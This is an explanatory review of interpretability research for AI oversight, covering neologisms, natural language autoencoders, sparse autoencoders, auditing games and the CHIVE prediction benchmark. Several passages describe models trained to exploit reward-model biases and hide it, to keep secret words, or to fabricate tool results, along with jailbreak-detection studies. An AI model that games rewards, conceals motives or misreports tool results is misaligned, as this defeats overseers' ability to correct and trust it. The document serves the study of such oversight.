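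In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a new word's effect remains when the word is translated into English. They trained words for seven known concepts on Gemma-3-4B, using 2,100 examples each. They then asked the model what each word meant and put its reply into the prompt in place of the word. They scored both the word and the reply by how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each one closed.

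| Concept | New word | Gemma's description of it | Gemma's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A long description usually works almost as well as the word, but it can fail badly, as with "like". Single existing words seldom work nearly as well. These results support the case for new words, although the test was run on the model, not on people.

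The difference between readers matters because some of Gemma's synonyms make sense only to models. Its synonyms for the word that meant single-sentence answers included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. A description can therefore predict a model's behaviour well and work across models while being meaningless to people.

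Unfamiliar words are also hard for models. According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), replacing one word with a recently coined near-synonym almost halved machine translation performance on average. In the experiments above, models could read the new words but not write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains the output side too, so the model can write the new words.

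Some of what a model represents might be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone trained into a model. The model may be unable to state its trigger even when other techniques can detect it.

### Teaching a concept without naming it

People can also learn a concept from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They looked for directions $v$ in its activations that separate the line of play it prefers from inferior ones:

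$$v \cdot z^{+}_t \ge v \cdot z^{-}_t \quad \text{at each step } t$$

Here $z^+_t$ and $z^-_t$ are the activations along the preferred and the inferior line. The team kept only directions that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those directions didn't seem specific enough to AlphaZero's games as opposed to human ones, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

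The students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, without verbal explanation, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
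|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's choice in new positions, so this also tests simulatability. The NSG is about 29%, close to what the best models' explanations achieved with simulators in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes with this pattern can't have one below about 0.32. The gain is more than twice that minimum, so it probably isn't just chance. But it may not all come from learning the concepts. The study had no untaught comparison group, the new puzzles may have been easier, and the solutions may only have prompted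 the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

The researchers themselves had trouble putting the concepts into words. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any label oversimplifies. A person might learn to predict a model without being able to tell a colleague what they have learned, which would be a problem for an auditor who has to write a report.

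### Learning time as a measure of cost

Computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for this kind of teaching in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that Michie called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine can teach people what it has learned in a form that makes them perform measurably better than people who learn from the examples by themselves. Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2018. Their participants couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a program had learned.

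Translation cost could be measured in hours by comparing people who study examples with and without explanations. Suppose one group studies examples with explanations for two hours and then predicts a model correctly on 80% of new cases, while another studies only the examples for two hours and reaches 70%. The explanations have added 10 percentage points, or 5 points per hour of study. If the second group needs six hours in total to reach 80%, the explanations have saved four hours per person. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which a person discusses a concept with the model and then predicts it on new examples.

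Such a measure would include the effort of learning a dictionary, which the bit counts leave out, and it would differ between readers, as it should. We can't calculate it from the chess study, because all the grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and none studied without AlphaZero's solutions. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) included a self-taught group. Participants trained on electrical circuits and then took tests in two related domains, with machine-written explanations, expert-written ones or none. The machine-written explanations weren't yet enough to teach people the strategy.

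### Hours and money

Attribution graphs are among the most labour-intensive explanations. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding one took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of tens of words. At three hours per 50 words, a 7,500-word transcript would take 450 hours, or about 11 working weeks. It would probably take longer, because distant parts of a text affect each other. AI assistance may have reduced the time since then, but no newer figure seems to be available.

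In those hours, researchers can test what causes a model's answer as well as describe how the model reaches it. Šekrst and Geld describe a graph of how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, in which a "Texas" feature becomes active before the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard such interventions as the best available standard but conclude that they don't scale to models that people use billions of times a day.

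Labelling features automatically is much cheaper per feature. Researchers seldom publish a price, so any figure depends on assumptions. If a language model reads and writes 5,000 tokens to label a feature, at $1 per million tokens, each label costs half a cent and a dictionary of 16 million features costs $80,000. The earlier estimate for testing a dictionary on people was $57 million. Checking the labels with a simulator would cost extra, and someone would still have to read the important ones.

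An NLA is expensive to train and to run. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and raised explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,700, not counting the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token of a production training run, and impractical even for a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

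If each token in a 10,000-token transcript gets a 500-token description, the descriptions total 5 million tokens. Assuming a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, the transcript takes half an hour to read and the descriptions take 250 hours, more than six working weeks. Generating the descriptions would cost $50 at an assumed $10 per million tokens, and paying someone $50 an hour to read them would cost $12,500.

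Overseers can avoid most of this reading by having another language model search and summarize the text, but they then depend on a second translator, which may also make mistakes. They can also read descriptions of only a random sample of tokens. Reading 50 descriptions takes about 75 minutes, but a sample of that size has only a 39% chance of including any token from a particular 100-token passage in a 10,000-token transcript.

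### Describing many tokens at once

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a different way to reduce the number of descriptions, called mean-pooling. They scaled the activations of several neighbouring tokens to the same length, averaged them, and had the NLA describe the average. Under the same assumptions as before, the savings for a 10,000-token transcript are large.

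| Tokens per average | Descriptions | Tokens of explanation | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 250 hours |
| 16 | 625 | 312,500 | 16 hours |
| 64 | 157 | 78,500 | 4 hours |
| 256 | 40 | 20,000 | 1 hour |

How much averaging weakens a signal depends on how many tokens the signal lasts. Averaging over 64 tokens divides the strength of a concept active at only one of them by 64. Unrelated content that varies randomly from token to token shrinks too, but only by a factor of 8, the square root of 64, so the concept becomes eight times harder to pick out. A concept active at all 64 tokens keeps its full strength and becomes eight times easier to pick out.

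Bazzani and Mossing found both effects in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, they used versions of the model trained to keep a secret word. Descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's reply, and less often when each average covered more tokens. In another test, the model had to look up a fact or check a status with a broken tool, and it made up the result without saying so. Signs of this were about equally common throughout the invented passage. Averaging over more tokens made them easier to find until the average covered more than the passage, and then they became harder to find. The results of this second test varied a lot between training runs.

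Training the NLA partly on averages helped it recover the secret word from wide windows, without making it noticeably worse on single tokens. An overseer could also start with wide windows and read individual tokens only where something seems wrong. Reading all 40 wide descriptions and then every token in two suspicious windows would take about 14 hours instead of 250. But this works only if the wide description hints at the problem, and a thought like "nobody will check this code" may last only a single token.

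## Do better scores make overseers better at finding and predicting problems?

The simulatability tests compared predictions made with and without an explanation. Researchers can make the same comparison for performance on an oversight task, such as finding a hidden flaw. They call the improvement uplift. Several groups have measured it for SAEs and NLAs, usually with AI agents as the overseers.

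### A model with a planted motive

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask investigators who don't know the flaw to find it. The researchers know the flaw, so they can grade the investigators' reports.

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the best-known game in 2025. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases as common to all reward models. Some are harmless, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and others are harmful, such as scoring answers lower when they tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

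An investigator who talks to this model can notice odd habits, such as chocolate in every recipe or requests for tips. To win, the investigator has to discover that the model does this to exploit reward-model biases it has learned about.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI agents as the investigators and found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to their success. But the SAE that helped had been trained on the same data as the flawed model, including the invented documents. Agents with an SAE trained without those documents failed. The useful SAE may therefore have been little more than an indirect way to search for incriminating text, which might be extremely rare or absent in a real model's training data.

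Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training an NLA and an SAE on generic data only. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it didn't know about the published game. It could always talk to the target, and the researchers varied its other tools. Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the NLA found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

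| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins rise from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| All stages | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Only the stage with the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

The NLA didn't help in the last case because searching already worked well. Agents that could search only this stage's data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did better than agents that could search all the data, which expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there.

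With a win rate of 12% to 15%, the agent misses the motive in at least 85% of runs. Ten independent runs would include at least one win 72% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 26% for agents that win 3% of the time. But the researchers could recognise a winning report because they had planted the motive. An overseer would have to work out which of the ten reports to believe, with eight or nine of them lacking the right answer.

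The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the reply, and found one describing this as a known reward-model bias. Such descriptions were most common at the token that opens the model's turn. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the concept the agent needed most.

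The comparison isn't quite equal, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the flawed model. Its own training data never mentioned the Oxford study, but its weights already contained knowledge of the study, and some descriptions named it. An auditor of a real model could start from the same kind of copy, so this is a fair test of the method in practice. It is weaker evidence that the activations contained the motive, since the verbalizer could have produced it from knowledge in its weights. Still, the activation does seem to matter, because the NLA at two-thirds depth presumably had the same starting weights, and it mentioned individual biases but missed the motive.

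Choosing a layer is also a practical problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An overseer looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have earlier work like that to guide the choice.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers added a rule that gives credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the 2025 grader undervalued such evidence. They tuned the grader until it agreed with two authors on 22 reports and then left it unchanged. The rule is reasonable, but because of it and the different investigator, the win rates can't be compared with those from 2025. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

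### Does an NLA become more useful as its score improves?

The auditing game compares having an NLA with not having one, so it doesn't show whether a higher reconstruction score would have produced more wins. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separately tested three Claude NLAs during their training, using five tasks with known answers. Results improved as explained variance rose, though sometimes only a little. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

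Explained variance was a poor guide to which model's NLA did best. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance throughout but the best results on four of the five tasks. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cause. The tasks also can't show that an NLA gives an overseer anything new, because a language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all of them.

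Bazzani and Mossing later published tests closer to auditing. Some concern latent knowledge, which is information a model has but can't or won't report. They chose three facts about a text's author that help a model predict the next word but that a chatbot seldom has reason to state: a blogger's age group, the era when a book's author wrote, and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its activations than from the text itself.

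This is direct evidence that an NLA can help an overseer find what a model leaves out, but it has two limits. First, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen just from reading the text, so an overseer of a small model could ask a larger one instead. An overseer of the strongest model has no larger one to ask, but a model that strong can probably state these facts itself, so researchers would need to test the NLA on other facts. Second, the verbalizer may infer some of these facts itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could in principle describe things that the activation doesn't contain.

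Another test is whether a judge can tell why Qwen got a multiple-choice question wrong. Qwen sees 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If it picks the marked answer, it may have followed the square or may not have known the right answer. Bazzani and Mossing find out which by removing the square and asking again. The judge must work this out from the NLA's description of the activation at the last square. Unlike a question about the text, this one depends on what Qwen would have answered without the square.

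The tests were run throughout the training of 12 NLAs, three from each of four training recipes. Results on every test improved greatly in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but results on the different tests diverged.

| What the description has to reveal | After the first 100 steps | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| A word that the model was trained to keep secret | Mostly keeps improving | Training rewards it, but the NLA is still learning |
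| A concept that researchers added to the activations | Mostly keeps improving | Same |
| Whether the misleading square changed the answer | No further gain | The activation may not contain it |
| The blogger's age group | No further gain | Same |
| How Qwen solved a maths problem without writing out steps | Declines | The activation contains it, but training rewards other content more |
| The era of the book | Declines | Same |

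A developer who keeps the NLA version with the best explained variance gets one that is worse at describing how the model solved a maths problem than a version from much earlier in training.

The descriptions in these experiments were limited to 150 tokens, which helps explain the decline. Suppose that using ten tokens to write "uses Vieta's formula" lowers the reconstruction error by 0.001, while using ten tokens to quote the problem lowers it by 0.005. Training will favour the quotation, so the overseer will get words that were already in the transcript instead of the method.

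One of Bazzani and Mossing's variants shows how much of the score can come from quotation. Its verbalizer received the activations at 12 neighbouring tokens and had to describe the last one. The descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Explained variance was about 0.8, but a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached 0.64. An overseer already has the text, so the description adds the rise from 0.64 to 0.8, which is 44% of the variance that the text alone leaves unexplained. Reporting that baseline alongside explained variance would make the score more informative for any NLA.

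The share of true claims can mislead in a similar way. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a judge could verify and penalized false ones throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, a short announcement of a Korean-language event became an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. Accuracy rose substantially, and the only clear loss was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts added to the activations.

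This change, together with inputs from more layers and earlier tokens, improved most of the test results. It didn't help with the misleading square or the blogger's age. Age was harder to infer from the text than the other two facts, even for Opus 4.8, so Qwen's activations may contain little information about it.

### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

The test with the black square covers one kind of influence on a model's answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to unexpected behaviour in real conversations. Its system, CHIVE, which came out in August, samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI agent picks out prompts where the model does something surprising. The agent then edits the prompt and samples again to find the cause. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

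In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the parameter names instead of following the arithmetic.

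Each experiment can be turned into a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop the rest. With 30 responses, chance can easily move a rate by 10 or 15 points but almost never by 50. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had considered each one a possible cause worth testing.

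Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the original transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- An NLA, which describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
- An SAE, which lists the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per call.

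The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with models from two other companies as the predictor.

| What the predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
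| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools didn't help Opus with claims about Qwen3-8B either. Changing the number of calls or tokens moved Opus's score on Gemma by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is compatible with no effect. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, but scores didn't rise.

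The NLA's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%) came with a description that identified the changed part as the cause of the behaviour. Searching the descriptions at every token raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of tokens doesn't explain the low rate.

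Weaker hints were common but not very useful. At least one description seemed to support the claim in 47% of true cases and 30% of false ones. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, finding such a hint raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 0.47/(0.47 + 0.30), or 61%. Most of that information was already in the transcript, so adding the hints to the predictor's own estimate changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

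The NLA changed Opus's answers, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. An overseer who would rather investigate a false cause than miss a real one would have been better off without the tool.

In one example of this, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and replacing it there removed the behaviour. From the transcript alone, Opus gave a 56% probability that the default setting was the cause. The NLA's descriptions included examples of famous streamers, which was relevant because xqc is one, but this pointed to the wrong cause, and Opus lowered its estimate to 32%.

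In another case, the NLA helped. Gemma had misread an expression in some machine-recovered code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned this idea but never the surrounding code, so Opus correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the expression without that code.

### How far the negative result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to generalise too far from CHIVE. Anyone who can query the model can run the edit, so nobody needs a tool for these questions. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2 in calls to Opus, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Consulting the NLA isn't obviously cheaper. Five calls covering 32 tokens each can return 160 descriptions, which cost $0.80 at 500 tokens per description and the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier.

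Interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well in a test because of a suspicion it never voiced. CHIVE is only a proxy for such cases. Failure on questions with clear answers is a bad sign for harder ones, but the two kinds of question may differ in important ways.

CHIVE also lets the predictor read activations but not use steering or similar interventions, which would come too close to running the experiment itself. Its result therefore doesn't cover those methods. The best achievable score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without testing them. CHIVE investigates only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, so it would exclude a flaw that appears in one response in a thousand.

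The auditing games probably gave different results because their behaviours were planted. Training a model to hide a motive or a secret word tends to leave concepts in its activations that are unrelated to the conversation. An investigator can win by looking for anything the prompt doesn't explain, such as the concept of reward models in a conversation about omelettes. When behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. Anthropic has built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, to compare tools across many such games. But more games of this kind can't show whether a motive that develops by accident would stand out as clearly as a planted one.

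Another defence is that NLAs are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them, but in four of Anthropic's published cases an overseer could have got the hypotheses without looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues took these cases, including the English questions that Claude answered in Russian, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. They asked for the five most likely explanations. The cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in 6 to 10 out of 10 attempts, depending on the case and the model.

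This weakens the published cases as evidence for NLAs, but it doesn't apply to every use of them. The older models started from a written description of the behaviour, so someone had already noticed it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that NLAs may help with searching thousands of transcripts for behaviour nobody has noticed.

Another approach is to train models to predict their own behaviour, without translating their activations. After training on CHIVE's results, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B could predict how edits would affect their own behaviour about as well as Opus could from the transcript. But in tests with two small models, another model trained on the same data predicted the target equally well, so the training had apparently taught facts about the target's behaviour rather than a way for the target to look inside itself. The evidence on this point is mixed, because Mayne and colleagues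 found that a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations did. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to write free-form explanations, these helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

### SAE features as detectors

An overseer who already knows what to look for needs a detector, and the usual one is a linear probe trained on labelled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could improve on linear probes at recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and tested them on others that used different jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards. They reasoned that a detector built from a few clear concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features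 of the training prompts.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B did better on the new prompts than detectors built from SAE features. The probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on those prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. Detectors that used about 20 features fit them and worked on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

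To see whether the SAE had discarded relevant information, Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on its reconstructions. The probe scored 0.0018 lower than with the original activations on prompts like those in training, and 0.048 lower on the new prompts, about 27 times the loss. On the new prompts, using reconstructions raised the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one from about 0.1% to about 5%. A reconstruction that seems to preserve a concept almost perfectly on familiar inputs can therefore still make a detector worse on new ones, where overseers most need it to work.

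SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the correction too.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison across 113 classification tasks. For each task, they picked the most promising detector from a set of standard methods, then picked again with SAE detectors added to the set. Adding SAE detectors gave no advantage, even with few examples, wrong labels or a change in the type of text (*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*). SAE detectors won on 2.2% of tasks when all methods used only the last token of a text, and on 8.7% when all methods could use the whole text. They won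 on 19.6% when only the SAE detectors could use the whole text.

The same study directly tests whether better scores lead to better detectors. Newer SAEs had smaller reconstruction errors and did less damage to the model's predictions at the same L0, but their detectors were not better by a statistically significant margin.

Smith and colleagues' team deprioritized SAE research because of these and similar results. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team later moved towards judging its methods on measurable tasks connected to safety.

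### Are SAEs better at discovery?

Samuel Marks, who led the work on the original auditing game, argued in an online exchange with the DeepMind researchers that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce detectors that generalise better. For instance, harmful intent might combine dozens of simpler concepts. On this view, the detector tests show that detection didn't need interpretability, but they show little about whether SAEs find the right concepts. Neel Nanda of DeepMind replied that overseers care about harmful intent, so if a simple probe finds it and SAEs don't, that counts against SAEs.

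In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs do poorly at detecting, adding or removing a concept specified in advance, where other methods can use labelled examples or put the concept in a prompt. SAEs do better at finding concepts that no one has specified. They produce a long but manageable list of candidates, from which a researcher can select those that predict some outcome.

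In one example, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. Hypotheses from SAE features were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful. A similar study of data used to train chatbots found that the human raters had often preferred toxic responses. Errors matter less in generating hypotheses than in detection, where no second step makes up for missed cases. If a feature for "surprise" misses half the surprising headlines, a researcher can still label the headlines directly and check whether surprise predicts clicks.

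The auditing game is a partial counterexample to this argument. Finding a hidden motive is a discovery task, but the SAE trained on generic data didn't help because it had no feature for the motive. An SAE can only be used to find concepts it has learned, and the headline studies trained their SAEs on the texts being explained. Simpler methods can sometimes make the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also expose flaws in their datasets, although SAE features made this easier.

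Marks thinks that only about a third of interpretability's expected value comes from discovering unexpected problems. Most of the rest would come from cases where overseers know what worries them but have no data that isolates it. One of Marks's examples is distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what people expect to hear, which ARC calls the direct translator and the human simulator. If people can't produce examples on which the two disagree, they can't train a probe to tell them apart. The detector tests don't cover this case, since they all start from labelled examples. One participant in the exchange doubted that it would arise often, because overseers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

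### The results by oversight task

CHIVE is relevant to two of the overseer's three tasks. The predictor has to anticipate how the model will respond to a changed prompt and distinguish true accounts of the model's behaviour from plausible false ones.

| Task | Test | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new inputs, and tell true accounts from false ones | CHIVE | No gain over reading the transcript | No gain over reading the transcript |
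| Find what the model leaves out | Auditing game without training data | No reliable gain | 12–15% wins, against under 3% |
| Find what the model leaves out | Facts about authors that Qwen reports poorly | Not tested | More accurate than Qwen reading the text |
| Detect a known danger | Harmful intent with new jailbreaks | Worse than a linear probe | Not tested |

The clearest gains are all for NLAs and concern information that a model leaves out. In the auditing game, researchers planted the missing information. The facts about authors arose naturally, but they are harmless, and a stronger model can infer them from the text. No test in the table combines a naturally arising secret with a reliable way to check the answer, probably because researchers would already have to know the secret to check it.

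Among the scores, only the fidelity measures have been compared directly with usefulness. SAEs with lower reconstruction error and less damage to the model's predictions didn't produce better detectors. For NLAs, explained variance rose along with every test result early in training, but after that it no longer reliably predicted them.

Researchers have checked the bit counts against pen strokes, known shapes and small networks, but nobody seems to have given auditors two dictionaries of equal fidelity and different description length to see which one helps more. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test for unexplained dimensionality or ARC's surprise accounting either. Simulatability differs because CHIVE uses a form of it as the result to be improved, but we don't yet know whether the explanations that score best on it also help an agent win an auditing game.

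The auditing games also don't include a dictionary with partly random features, a control that Korznikov and colleagues recommend for other SAE tests. Without this control, a future win with an SAE could come from auditors having many labelled directions to search rather than from the SAE having learned the right ones.

Language models also played the investigator, the judge or the predictor in all the 2026 experiments with NLAs described here. In Hong and Roth's comparison, explanations helped simulators much more than they helped people, so a human auditor may not make the same gains in the auditing game. A human may not repeat the failures either, since a person might have ignored the talk of famous streamers and noticed the default setting.
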